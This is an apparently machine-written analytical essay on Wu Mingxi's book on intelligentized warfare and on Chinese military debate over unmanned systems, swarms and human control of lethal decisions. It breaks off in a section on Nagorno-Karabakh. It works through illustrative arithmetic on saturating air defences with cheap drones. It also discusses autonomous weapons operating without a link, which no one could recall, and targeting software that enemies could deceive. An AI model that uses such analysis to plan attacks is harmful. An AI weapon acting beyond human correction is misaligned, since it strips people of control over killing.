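# Wu Mingxi on unmanned systems and swarms as the main force of future war

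## The book, its author and the Chinese debate before 2020

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military's term for a form of war in which artificial intelligence shapes sensing, command and weapons. Officers, engineers and academics in China have written about it extensively since about 2016, and many of them forecast that unmanned systems, meaning vehicles and weapons with no person aboard, will become an army's main force, the part that does most of the fighting. Wu Mingxi, a Chinese weapons researcher, took up this forecast in his book 智能化战争——AI军事畅想. The National Defense Industry Press in Beijing published it in 2020, and Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, listed it in the bibliography of *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs* (2021).

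Routledge's author note for the English edition, *Intelligent Warfare* (2022), describes Wu as a research fellow who has spent decades on defence technology, equipment development and revolutions in military affairs. The only post it lists is deputy director of the Intelligent Weapons and Equipment Technology Committee of the China Ordnance Society, a learned society for the weapons field. That post places him in the ordnance profession but involves neither command nor writing doctrine. The note gives no employer or military rank.

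The book's sixteen chapters are divided into two parts. The first has seven chapters on theory, the longest of which covers how warfare changes as it becomes intelligent. The second has nine on applications, starting with Chapter 8, "Unmanned Operations", and later chapters cover cyberspace, hypersonic weapons, cities and the "gray zone" between peace and war. The English edition also discusses recent wars, including the drone war in Nagorno-Karabakh. French defence librarians catalogue *Intelligent warfare* under 2023, while a French bookseller lists Wu's book under both July 2022 and January 2024. The librarians give Wu's birth year as 1963 and name the translators as Qichao Zhu and Chaowei Pang (Zhu Qichao and Pang Chaowei in Chinese order).

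The book does not carry much authority, and its subtitle reflects this: 畅想 means letting the imagination run. Routledge chose the soberer "prospects", while one library catalogue lists the book as *Intelligent wars*, with "visions" in the subtitle, which is closer to the Chinese. The official position is found elsewhere. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards the informatized form, with intelligentized warfare "on the horizon". The National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy 2020* went further, and Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads it as a decisive turn in the doctrine of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. That reading may overstate what a university's book on strategy can do, but the National Defense University's book still has more authority than a single researcher's vision.

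### The terms

Informatized warfare (信息化战争) is the form of war that intelligentized warfare is supposed to succeed, built on networks, sensors and precision weapons. In 2013 the PLA's Academy of Military Science contrasted it with mechanized war, in which armies win with matter and energy, by destroying things and killing people. In informatized war they win through better information, which makes joint operations efficient and lets them paralyse the enemy's chain of command, for instance by cyberattack. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University define intelligentized warfare as war "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". In an informatized missile battery, for example, a network carries a satellite fix to an officer, who works out what it shows and what to hit. If the battery were intelligentized, software would sort the information, rank the targets and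 perhaps pick one.

Chinese authors agree on little beyond that. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, written for the American research organisation CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) reviewed 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020 and found no settled definition of intelligent warfare.

Wu's forecast depends on the distinction between "unmanned" and "autonomous". An unmanned system has nobody aboard, while autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out its actions without human input. The American Predator drone is unmanned but still needs many people. Kania pointed out in *The Human Factor in the "Unmanned" Systems of the People's Liberation Army* (2017), written for the Washington think tank CNAS, that large drones of this kind often take more people to operate than a typical crewed aircraft. An army could therefore fill its front line with unmanned machines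 and still need as many people, though moving them out of range would be worthwhile.

A swarm is a group of unmanned systems that coordinate with one another. In September 2019 ten drones hit two Saudi oil facilities and cut Saudi output by 5.7 million barrels a day, about half the country's production. Li Xia, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, attributes the attack to Yemen's Houthi forces in *无人机揭开新战争范式的面纱* ("Drones Unveil a New Paradigm of War", 2020). He treats these as ten cheap drones and the swarm as the next step up. He supposes that if the attackers had managed a dense swarm strike, the Saudi oil company would have had to rebuild.

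The remaining terms describe the person's position relative to the "loop", American colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

- **In the loop:** a person controls each action. A drone pilot watches a video feed and fires every missile personally.
- **On the loop:** a person supervises and can step in. A ship's defences shoot at incoming missiles by themselves while an officer watches, ready to stop them.
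- **Outside the loop:** a person sets the task and leaves the machine to it. A commander gives a swarm an area and a type of target, then waits for the result.

### What Chinese writers took from the Americans

Much of the early Chinese thinking started from American programmes. Kania (2017), in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化* ("digital, networked, intelligent"), traced it to close study of the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort to keep its military lead through new technology. PLA theorists also analysed Deep Green, a project by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to build software that would predict how a battle might unfold and help a commander compare options. The other great influence was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in spring 2016. PLA strategists took its victory as evidence that a machine could handle the kind of complex planning that war demands,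 although in Go, unlike in war, both players see the whole board and the rules never change.

The Third Offset emphasized human-machine teaming, in which people and machines divide the work on a task. Some Chinese writers looked further ahead to a battlefield "singularity", a point where fighting moves too fast for human thought. Kania suspected the PLA might be readier than the Americans to take people out of the loop, partly because its commanders distrust subordinates and prefer to make decisions themselves. That may be so, but such commanders may also be reluctant to delegate to software.

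After discussing the Saudi attack, Li Xia turned to the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020 by a Hellfire missile from an American MQ-9 Reaper. He called the strike a textbook case of surgical targeting. The Reaper was old equipment, first flown in 2001, and people flew it remotely, so the strike showed how far a drone could reach but very little about autonomy.

Chinese authors also had a Russian example. The Washington Times (2019) reported on a Chinese military article that describes an assault in Syria in late 2015 with six tracked robot vehicles, four wheeled ones and one drone. According to the article, the attack killed 70 Islamic State fighters and was the first by a mainly robotic force. Even if the account is accurate, one attack with eleven machines on a single position is weak evidence for a theory of future war.

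### Machines in front, people behind

The forecast had taken its standard form by 2018, when Li Jiafu wrote of a shift from people fighting with unmanned support to unmanned systems fighting with human support. The fullest survey of such views is *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Japanese original 2020), by Iida Masafumi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Iida worked largely from the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, and found broad agreement that unmanned systems would take the leading role on the battlefield.

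Li Fenglei, who works for the state missile and aerospace firm CASIC, gave Wu one of the clearest versions of this idea. In his account, machines move to the front and handle the tactical side of the war, while people move to the rear, where they decide strategy and command the campaign. Because those people must control platforms scattered over a wide area, everything has to be connected, and the side with the better algorithms wins. Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao expected the relationship between people and machines to change from master and servant to partners, with unmanned forces sometimes carrying out missions independently.

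The same reversal appeared in less dramatic work. A writer in PLA Daily (February 2020) wanted machines to take over the labour-intensive processing of reconnaissance data and do it autonomously, with people assisting. He summed up informatized operations as war with people in the loop and intelligentized operations as war with "data in the loop".

The examples these authors gave were often more modest than their slogans. One naval commentary in Iida's survey describes drones scouting for enemy ships, jamming, acting as decoys and relaying communications. Most of these tasks support crewed aircraft, an arrangement that Li Jiafu expected to disappear. An article on miniature drones proposed using them to assassinate individuals with small explosive charges, but its other two uses were spying and reconnaissance.

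Swarms come closer to being a main force, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that they drew more discussion than other unmanned concepts. Lan Shunzheng, of the Yuanwang think tank, argued that 3D printing makes small drones cheap enough to mass-produce, and that AI then lets dozens, hundreds or even thousands of them attack together. The swarm can carry on after losing some members, and it can divide the work, with some drones scouting or jamming while others strike. If the defender has to use expensive weapons against cheap drones, the attacker gains even from drones that never reach their targets. Another author wrote in PLA Daily that a dispersed swarm is also harder to destroy and can get through defences more easily.

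This argument is decent, but it is based on prices and numbers rather than evidence from any battle. It also depends on the drones continuing to coordinate while an enemy tries to jam them. PLA Daily assumes they can, since it defines a swarm as platforms that organise themselves, adapt and communicate with one another.

### Who decides

Chinese writers disagreed, however, about who should decide what machines attack if machines do the fighting. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science offered the most careful division of these decisions, by level of command.

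At the tactical level, which includes choosing targets and permitting attacks, they wanted AI to command air, missile and network defence because human reactions are too slow. People would keep direct command where the political stakes are high, the objective is special or the environment is complex. At the campaign level, AI could take over part of the planning and resource allocation. At the strategic level, people would keep the final say, including over when to start and end the fighting and over weapons that can kill on a large scale. The tactical exception is the weak point because "a complex environment" describes most battlefields, so a cautious commander could use it to keep nearly all the authority that the rule gives to AI.

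Others took stronger positions on both sides of the question of whether machines would replace people. Li Minghai of the National Defense University thought that advances in neural networks might one day allow strategic decisions with no human involvement. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?* (2019) also includes his forecast of heavy reliance on unmanned systems and a much shorter decision cycle. Wang Ronghui, at the army's academy for armoured forces, insisted that people would remain the designers and commanders of war because machines could not match their creativity. Most of the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan read favoured human control, while a minority expected machines to replace people completely.

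The army's own newspaper, PLA Daily, printed concerns as well as enthusiasm. One contributor (May 2020) warned that human supervision could weaken or vanish at every level from tactics to strategy. He imagined a fully automated battlefield on which AI, at the first shot, locks on to everything from missile silos to aircraft carriers. Each side would have less time to respond and so more reason to strike first. He also doubted the AI's reliability, because algorithms trained on large data sets are fragile when an enemy poisons the data, and several AI systems on one battlefield can interfere with each other. He expected states to press on anyway because none dares to fall behind.

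### A new kind of war, or a better version of the old one

These disputes rested on a question about how fast AI would improve. Li Shijiang and colleagues compared intelligentized warfare to gunpowder and the steam engine, each of which made older armies obsolete. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the PLA's infantry college, called it the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, took a middle position, arguing that intelligentized warfare grows out of informatized warfare because AI is a kind of information technology, but that it could still prove as revolutionary as nuclear weapons if the technology develops as hoped. Iida attributes the split to expectations about AI. Writers who thought it would soon match or surpass human intelligence foresaw a break with informatized warfare, while those who expected a gradual aid to human thinking foresaw continuity.

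The civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), argued that AI improves informatized war without replacing it. They described current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. In their analysis, it makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, lets forces work in looser networks without a fixed centre, and speeds up Boyd's cycle. They also thought the nuclear balance would hold, a much less alarming conclusion than the one in PLA Daily that May.

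Their position matters for judging Wu because it separates two claims that the slogans combine. Unmanned weapons can become cheap and numerous, and even make up most of an army, without any machine taking over the decisions.

Wu's main title wasn't new either. Pang Hongliang, a colonel at the National Defense University, had published a book with the same title, 智能化战争, in 2004, according to the author's biography in a reader's online notes on *智能化戦争*, a later book of his in Japanese. According to the same notes, Pang argued that war between machines would spare soldiers' lives and that better algorithms would let one person handle more drones. Routledge advertises Wu's book as offering a similar hope, that fighting through virtual and unmanned systems may avoid the brutality of older wars. Pang also saw a drawback, that going to war becomes politically easier when soldiers stop dying. The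 forecast that unmanned systems would become the main force, the idea of the swarm and the title were all in circulation already, which left Wu to add detail on how, and in what stages, machines displace people.

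## How unmanned systems become the main force

The publisher's keywords for Wu's book include unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles, so the book covers more than the flying drones that most of the debate is about.

Routledge's summary describes only the end state, without stages or dates. Chinese authors writing at about the same time were more explicit, and their reasoning is a decent guide to how an army might get from today's drones to the war Wu imagines, though he may not have agreed with every step.

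### Why machines should do the fighting

Lei Yuanshen, one of the Chinese experts who endorsed *Intelligent wars*, singled out Wu's emphasis on science and technology as the drivers of war's evolution. That view is orthodox in the PLA. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) traces it to Marxism, in which material conditions produce the prevailing "form of warfare" and armies have to adapt to it. On this view, machines will replace soldiers whatever generals decide, and they can only influence how early their own armies adapt. The premise is convenient because it allows a forecast about armies to be based on a trend in equipment before anyone has shown that the machines win battles.

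The practical reasons are stronger. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, two Chinese authors whose 2021 work Puranen and Kukkola summarise, start with cost. An aircraft without a pilot needs no pressurised cockpit or other life support. Its operator needs less training than a pilot, and a fully autonomous machine needs none, because the manufacturer copies its software from the previous one. Machines can also survive pressure, radiation and accelerations that would kill a person, and they don't get frightened, tired or angry.

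The most important advantage of unmanned systems here is that they can be copied. An air force that loses an experienced pilot needs years to replace him, while an army with one good autonomous drone can have as many equally good ones as its factories can build. Faults are copied too, so drones running the same program can all make the same mistake at once, where soldiers would make different ones. An enemy who learns how to provoke that mistake can do so again. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews over 370 articles from PLA Daily, which describe large expected advantages from AI but also the risks of malfunctions, biased data and manipulation by an enemy.

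The savings also shrink as the machines get bigger, so the argument from cost mainly supports small drones. An American Reaper carries no crew but still costs tens of millions of dollars, because good sensors, weapons and satellite links are expensive.

Chinese authors cite the United States as evidence that the shift has begun. According to *Science of Military Strategy*, the National Defense University's textbook, drones carried out a steadily rising share of American strikes after 2001, eventually reaching a third. Another Chinese observer estimated in 2023 that unmanned systems would make up 60% of American forces by 2030 and 30% of Russia's by 2025.

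These figures measure different things. The share of strikes is some evidence of who does the fighting, although the Americans flew many of those strikes against enemies with hardly any air defence. The share of systems is very weak evidence, because if every soldier in an infantry company gets two disposable scouting drones, the company is two-thirds unmanned by that count even though the soldiers still do all the fighting.

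### The order in which people step back

PLA strategists expect autonomous systems to replace front-line fighters gradually and see the most potential in the air, according to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSBA. This makes sense because a drone at altitude has few obstacles to avoid, while a ground robot has to cope with ditches, rubble and bystanders. Underwater vehicles have to operate on their own for long stretches, whether or not their software is ready, because radio hardly carries through seawater.

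CSBA describes two routes for drones into air combat: a crewed "mothership" fighter could direct autonomous drones during the battle, or a swarm could overwhelm the enemy by itself. Chinese authors mostly expect these in that order, with drones first working beside people under their supervision, then becoming fully autonomous, and finally operating in autonomous swarms.

Hu and Sun put dates on a similar sequence. In their germinating phase (萌芽期), which peaks by about 2030, AI takes over routine work such as intelligence analysis, while people still fight and command. In the developed phase (发展期), which emerges around the 2050s, autonomous drones and small swarms take part in wars, increasingly with humans outside the loop, and the commander only sets the task. The mature phase (成熟期) comes at an unspecified time in the distant future. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can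 match people at almost any mental task, then takes charge of entire formations and independently designs and runs their operations.

Hu and Sun's forecast is far more cautious than the slogans about unmanned main forces suggest. They expect swarms to be small even in the 2050s, and to take part in wars rather than fight them alone.

The dates are guesses. Russian military authors, whom Puranen and Kukkola also read, thought autonomous combat robots would take 10 to 15 years to develop, which would mean the 2030s if counted from the early 2020s. In *China's UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application*, a US Army study of unmanned aircraft, Wood and Kite (2025) describe the PLA as aiming for intelligentized warfare by 2035, but Puranen and Kukkola found no official Chinese estimate of when it will fully arrive. Hu and Sun wrote in 2021, and AI has since advanced much faster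 than most people expected, so the 2050s may well be too late an estimate for the software.

The order is also open to doubt. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, judged PLA thinking about swarms to be more mature than its thinking about teaming, and swarms more likely to appear in a near-term war, though it considered neither fully realized (report quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). This reverses the usual Chinese sequence, in which teaming comes first. A plausible reason is that pilots must trust the drones that fly beside them, whereas a swarm has no crew nearby and its owner can accept losses.

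Mature thinking does not guarantee a working weapon, however. According to CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), China has developed and tested unmanned platforms since the 1960s but has largely lagged behind the leading military powers, particularly in research on autonomous and semi-autonomous swarms. An article in PLA Daily (2021) also supported the slower route, predicting that crewed and unmanned forces working together would remain most effective for a long time.

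In 2020, the year his book came out, Wu himself still saw command as a partnership of this kind, whatever role he expected soldiers to have at the front. Puranen and Kukkola cite his July article in PLA Daily for the idea of "hybrid intelligence" (混合智能), in which commanders and AI direct operations together.

### What a swarm adds

Lan Shunzheng argues that swarms are cheap and can tolerate losing members, but this does not explain how a swarm keeps working when nobody directs it. The usual idea is that each drone reacts to the few nearest to it, as starlings do in a flock, and passes on what it detects. The swarm therefore does not depend on any single drone or on a command post. Jia and Wang thought that looser networks of this kind would make a force markedly more flexible and better at surviving.

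As a swarm grows, the number of drones that get through can rise faster than the number sent. In an invented example, a defender has 60 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of hitting, and has to use them all before the attackers arrive. Against 30 drones, the defender can fire two at each, and on average about one drone gets through. Against 60, there is one interceptor per drone, and about 12 get through. Against 100, the interceptors stop about 48, and 52 get through.

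Once the drones outnumber the interceptors, the expected number that get through is N − pM, where N is the number of drones, M the number of interceptors and p the chance that each interceptor hits. Every extra drone beyond the sixtieth therefore gets through, because the defender has run out of interceptors, even though each one is as effective as before. This is called saturating a defence.

| Illustrative case | Drones reaching the defences | Interceptors | Chance that each hits | Drones that get through |
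|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small raid | 30 | 60 | 80% | about 1 |
| One interceptor per drone | 60 | 60 | 80% | 12 |
| Saturation | 100 | 60 | 80% | 52 |
| Cheaper interceptors | 100 | 300 | 60% | about 6 |
| Jamming stops 40 of 100 first | 60 | 60 | 80% | 12 |

The price difference makes the defender's position worse. If each drone costs $20,000 and each interceptor $400,000, the attacker has spent $2 million and the defender $24 million. Another 40 interceptors would cost $16 million more, and 20 drones would still get through.

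Suppose the defender instead has a cruder interceptor that costs $10,000 and hits only 60% of the time. For $3 million he can buy 300 of them and fire three at each of 100 drones, and about 6 drones will get through. If the attacker sends 200 drones, about 56 will get through, but the extra drones cost him another $2 million, and the defender can double his stock for $3 million. The two sides are now spending similar amounts, so whether saturation works depends on which side can produce more.

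If jamming stops 40 of the 100 drones before they reach the interceptors, the number that get through falls from 52 to 12. The attacker can offset this by launching about 167 drones, so that 100 still arrive. At $20,000 each, the extra drones cost only $1.3 million.

But that assumes jamming stops each drone independently. If all the drones depend on the same link or run the same software, jamming may stop all of them or none. With a 40% chance of stopping all 52, an average of 31 get through, but the number in any one attack is either 0 or 52. An attacker can't remove that risk by buying more of the same drone. He needs drones that fail in different ways, which are harder to mass-produce.

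Most of the swarm's power in this example comes from numbers and price rather than AI. A hundred simple drones that fly fixed routes and arrive together would saturate the defence just as well. Coordination helps once the drones are past the defence. If the 52 survivors each pick one of 52 equally attractive targets at random, many pick a target that another drone has also picked, so they hit only about 33 different ones. If they can divide the targets among themselves, they hit all 52.

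### From cheap and numerous to main force

Narang (2025), in *Chinese Military Drones and Appreciated Employment in Western Theatre Command*, a monograph from an Indian military think tank, reports the Chinese view that drones have already risen from auxiliary tools to core combat forces. The jobs that Wood and Kite list for the PLA's unmanned aircraft are evidence against this view. Only one of them, precision strike, consists of attacking with weapons. The others are reconnaissance, relaying data and communications, support for information operations, and logistics, which mostly help other forces fight.

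Holding ground is the hardest task for unmanned systems to take over. Drones can make a road too dangerous for the enemy to use, which may be enough to stop an advance. Controlling a town, however, requires months of searching cellars, guarding prisoners and telling fighters from civilians. Wu has a chapter on future urban operations, where this problem is worst, but Routledge's summary contains no answer to it.

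Other Chinese authors expect mixed groups of people and smaller unmanned systems to replace large, expensive platforms such as fighters and destroyers. That is easier to believe than the replacement of an infantry platoon, which is mostly people, because a destroyer is already a machine and its crew are there to run it.

Range is a particular problem for China. As Puranen and Kukkola point out, its current military guidelines direct the PLA towards Taiwan and the South China Sea, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide even at its narrowest. A drone that has to fly further needs more fuel or a bigger battery, which makes it larger and more expensive. If the drone in the example cost $200,000 instead of $20,000, the attacker's $2 million would buy only ten, and 60 interceptors would stop practically all of them. Crewed ships or aircraft could carry short-range drones most of the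 way, but the attack would then depend on a few of the expensive crewed platforms that the swarm was supposed to replace.

Supply gets less attention than it deserves. An army that launches 100 drones a day needs 3,000 a month, and people have to move, store, charge and repair them. Hu and Sun's point about copying applies to the software but not to the batteries. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found Chinese authors who named power supply as a weak point of intelligent forces, along with networks and command centres. Unmanned aircraft can make some of the deliveries, as they already do in the PLA, but they also need charging and repair. An enemy with long-range weapons will want to target the people who do this work.

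The PLA ought to take the objection about communications most seriously, because its own doctrine for informatized war aims to paralyse an enemy by cutting its communications, and a force of networked drones is an ideal target. The 2021 article in PLA Daily treated swarms, their networks and their links as targets for counter-drone forces, and noted that the defender has a fairly rich set of tools, including ordinary air defences. The keywords for Wu's book include cognitive radio, which finds free frequencies by itself, and constellations of small satellites, both of which would make links harder to cut.

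The more radical solution is to build drones that can carry on without a link, so that they don't stop when the army loses contact with them. That protects the swarm from jamming, but then nobody can correct it or call off its attack, and it has to rely on software that the PLA authors Takagi cites admit an enemy could deceive.

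## Machine speed and what is left for people to decide

Chinese military writers also argue that a drone's operator would be too slow even over an unjammable link. By one Chinese count, armies needed about three days to complete Boyd's cycle in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours over Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, drones found and hit targets almost in real time.

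Azerbaijan's armed drones were quick because each aircraft carried both the camera and the missile, so nobody had to pass the target to another unit. AI probably had little to do with their speed, and people still flew them. Armies can evidently save a great deal of time by cutting out waiting, but that is weak evidence that they must also remove people from the process.

Wu's own version of the argument is hard to establish because Routledge's summary of his book does not mention reaction times. The closest evidence is an 18-page passage by Wu that Puranen and Kukkola cite, alongside two other Chinese authors, for the idea of "supremacy of intelligence" (制智权). In Chinese theory, every form of war has something that the winner must dominate, such as information in informatized war. In intelligentized war, an army must also act on what it knows faster than the enemy can, by using better algorithms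 and data and by interfering with the thinking of people on the other side.

An army only has to be faster than its enemy, so if it uses that interference to confuse the enemy's commanders, its own commanders can be slower. Supremacy of intelligence therefore doesn't require removing people from decisions.

Whether a person is too slow also depends on the target. An anti-ship missile that flies a kilometre a second and comes over the horizon 30 kilometres away leaves the crew 30 seconds. If an officer takes 15 seconds to approve the shot, half the time is gone. Yuan Yun and colleagues wanted AI to command missile defence for this sort of reason. A fuel depot doesn't move, so a 15-second delay in attacking it makes little difference. The argument from speed is strong for shooting down missiles, which rarely kills anyone, but much weaker for planned attacks, which often kill people.

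Some authors stretch the argument about speed beyond combat. Xia Wenxiang and Qiu Hongze, writing in PLA Daily in June 2026, observe that combat now moves in seconds and conclude that the armed forces must change their "strategic management", meaning how they allocate resources and plan their development. Budgets, however, don't have to be settled in seconds, and Xia and Qiu do warn that a shorter planning cycle isn't always better.

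### One operator and 200 targets

In a mass attack, the problem is the queue of engagements awaiting an operator's approval. If software proposes 200 engagements and one operator spends 15 seconds approving each, the queue takes 50 minutes to clear. If the software flags the most doubtful 5% and the operator reviews only those ten, it takes two and a half minutes.

Twenty operators approving ten engagements each would also finish in two and a half minutes, and they would check every engagement. Flagging therefore saves the army 19 operators but no time. The PLA has about two million people in uniform, so it could find the extra operators, although each would need training and a working link to the drones.

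The harm from flagging depends on the mistakes it misses. Suppose that 10 of the 200 targets are wrong, such as buses that the software has mistaken for troop carriers, and that it flags 6 of them. Suppose also that the operator recognises every wrong target he looks at, which is optimistic when he has only 15 seconds for each.

| Illustrative arrangement | Time for review | Wrong targets attacked |
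|---|---|---|
| One operator approves all 200 | 50 minutes | 0 |
| Twenty operators approve 10 each | 2.5 minutes | 0 |
| One operator reviews the 10 flagged | 2.5 minutes | 4 |
| One operator reviews the 10 flagged and 10 others at random | 5 minutes | about 3.8 |
| Nobody reviews anything | none | 10 |

The software classified the four buses that get through with high confidence. Flagging works only when a program rates its own confidence as low, so it does little against a good decoy, corrupted data or an unfamiliar object that closely resembles a target. The unflagged 95% can also include errors where the software identified the target correctly but nobody programmed it to check for anything else, such as refugees in the back of a military truck.

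Repeated errors are worse. If the software mistakes 20 tractors for rocket launchers and flags none of them, an operator who reviews only flagged targets will never see a tractor. Checking ten of the other 190 targets at random is well worth the extra two and a half minutes, because it gives him about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one tractor, and he can then stop the whole attack. The check is much less useful for the four buses, since the chance of finding even one is about one in five, and it is useless if the drones don't wait for it.

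Somebody also has to choose the 5%. If the software flagged 20% instead, the review would take ten minutes and catch more mistakes. Whoever sets that number makes a decision about killing without seeing any targets, perhaps as an engineer working years before the war.

### Who decides to kill

Routledge's summary doesn't indicate whether Wu wants a person to approve each strike on a human target, to supervise, or only to set the rules in advance. Nor does it mention law, responsibility or loss of control. Wu ends the book with "Concluding Remarks: Is There a Bright Future?", which would be the natural place to discuss these concerns. The question in the title leaves room for doubt, but it doesn't establish Wu's position.

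Wu's book has chapters on AI and command, and Fei Aiguo, chairman of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, said in his endorsement that he had gained most from them. He didn't say how Wu divides the work between commanders and AI. A PLA Daily article of July 2020 on "hybrid intelligence" is a little more informative, if Wu wrote it. Puranen and Kukkola list both the article and the book under "Wu, M.", but a shared surname and initial are weak evidence that one man wrote both. In any case, commanders and AI could direct a war together under any of the three arrangements.

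Other Chinese authors are more specific. In a 2023 article that Puranen and Kukkola summarise, the commander sets broad objectives, the software offers several plans, and the commander picks one and develops it. Iida found a similar expectation that officers and AI would complement each other in making decisions. Xia and Qiu want people to set strategic goals and ethical limits while AI drafts the options, though they are writing about management rather than strikes. Russian military authors, by contrast, mostly keep AI in a supporting role and don't usually endorse merging it with human command.

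A PLA Daily article of June 2026 on joint operations gives the clearest case of people approving each strike. Once the system has found a target that may soon move, it plans the whole attack by itself, using a drone to jam the enemy, a missile to strike, and a reconnaissance aircraft to assess the damage. People are formally in the loop because they have to approve the plan, but they had no part in making it, and one approval covers all three actions. An officer who knows only what the software shows him about the target has little reason to refuse.

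Fixing rules in advance avoids that problem only if the commander knows what the rules will do. Jia and Wang describe AI as a tool that follows explicit rules, which is true of its arithmetic. But most modern AI is based on neural networks, which learn what a rocket launcher looks like from examples rather than from a written description. A commander therefore can't tell by reading the rules he has approved whether the system will mistake a tractor for a rocket launcher.

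### Doubts inside the army

The PLA's preferred public answer is that people must stay in charge. In August 2026, Liu Zhucheng and He Lijun described a lesson on this in PLA Daily. Soldiers in a company of the 77th Group Army had been joking about whether they would still need a commander once AI could direct a battle. The company then had an AI system, bound to a preset algorithm, and its political instructor, Lin, each play the commander. In the scenario, exhausted soldiers on a mountain march asked for ten minutes' rest. The AI checked their physical readings, found that they had not reached their limits and ordered them on. Lin let them rest for a few minutes and used the time to tell them how Chinese troops had pushed through to Samso-ri in the Korean War.

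The soldiers unsurprisingly preferred Lin, since the algorithm apparently considered little except their physical condition. A program that also weighed morale might well have let them rest. Lin's better argument was that even a more capable AI can't take responsibility for a decision.

The PLA also has its own reasons to like this conclusion. It has long counted political indoctrination and willpower among its advantages, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan point out that AI and autonomy could make both matter less. They found that many Chinese authors defend human control on the Marxist and Maoist grounds that people are the decisive factor in war. One argument is that people will always have to design and produce the machines. This is a weak defence of control, because the person who designs a drone doesn't decide what it attacks years later.

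The worries about reliability are more concrete. Chinese authors wrote in their survey that AI can fail when data are corrupted or too plentiful, that its conclusions are hard to interpret, and that it can't respond well to new situations. The last complaint was fair in 2020 but is weaker now, because AI copes with a far wider range of problems. Corrupted data is still a concern, since an enemy can keep looking for inputs that fool even a good system.

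The same authors raised three ethical issues. Autonomous weapons may be worse than soldiers at telling civilians from fighters. People who fight through a screen may become numb to killing, because they feel neither fear nor pain. It may be impossible to say who is responsible when something goes wrong, because many people build and use a weapon and its degree of autonomy can vary so much.

Those who want to keep a person in the loop rely on that person to hesitate, but someone who approves targets on a screen for 50 minutes may grow numb and stop hesitating long before the end. It is also hard to assign responsibility for mistakes. If the drones destroy 20 tractors, the operator never saw them, the commander approved a plan that looked sound, and the engineer who set the flagging at 5% may have retired. An army can name one of them as responsible in advance, which would at least give that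 person a reason to ask for more checks.

### Can war between machines be "civilized"?

In its summary of Wu's book, Routledge hopes for a less brutal kind of war, which it calls "future civilized warfare". If both sides send machines to fight, and the side that runs out of them gives up, far fewer soldiers will die.

But the examples in the same summary are a poor fit for this claim. They include the tracking of Osama bin Laden, the strike on Soleimani and the remote assassination of Iranian nuclear scientists. In all of these, a state targeted particular people, and technology made them easier to reach.

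Pang Hongliang thought that war becomes politically easier when soldiers stop dying, and that autonomous weapons also make it cheaper. In his 2018 book, which Puranen and Kukkola summarise, he therefore expected advanced powers to attack weaker opponents more often. He also thought limited wars could break out between great powers, because robotic forces would make escalation easier to manage. He imagined the great powers fighting these wars mainly with robots, at sea or in deserts, far from where people live.

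His argument means that the number of wars matters as well as the deaths in each one. If machines cut the deaths per war by 80%, five times as many wars would bring the total back to its original level. Nobody knows whether the drop in deaths per war would outweigh any rise in the number of wars, but a government that expects to lose no soldiers has one less reason to avoid fighting.

Pang has some evidence on escalation. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Calling it off would have been much harder if a pilot had died. But the incident involved a single drone, and neither side was losing a war.

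In *智能武器* ("Intelligent Weapons"), Huang Zhong (2020), a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, argued that a state facing defeat in an intelligent war could resort to tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative locally. Jia and Wang thought the nuclear balance would hold, and they also expected AI to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence. Huang's scenario requires only one government that would rather escalate than concede after its unmanned forces are beaten, and governments have kept fighting after far worse losses than a fleet of drones.

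Pang's setting is also a problem, because empty seas and deserts suit a war over an uninhabited reef but not one over Taiwan, where more than 23 million people live. Robots could fight the first battles in the strait, but China would still have to control the island's cities.

Chinese authors disagree about whether both sides would have such machines. Some in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey thought cheap robots would let weak countries "even the odds" against strong ones, while Huang expected the gap between rich and poor countries to widen. Both views could be right, since a poor country can buy cheap drones more easily than it can build good software to run them.

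If only one side has machines, most of the deaths will be on the other side. The fighters without machines can't win in the open, so they have a strong reason to hide among civilians, where software that can't tell fighters from civilians will do the most harm. They also have few enemy soldiers to shoot at, which makes the power supplies and networks behind the machines more attractive targets, and civilians depend on those as much as armies do.

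## What wars and armies have shown since 2020

### Nagorno-Karabakh

Wu's book appeared in Beijing in 2020, the same year as the war that its English edition uses as an example. Fighting broke out on 27 September between Azerbaijan and the Armenian forces that held Nagorno-Karabakh, and Azerbaijan won in 44 days. Whelan, a British air force officer, describes the terrible damage that Azerbaijan's armed drones did to entrenched troops. A front line that had stood since 1994 gave way. The trade magazine European Security & Defence (2021) called this the first modern war decided mainly by unmanned weapons.

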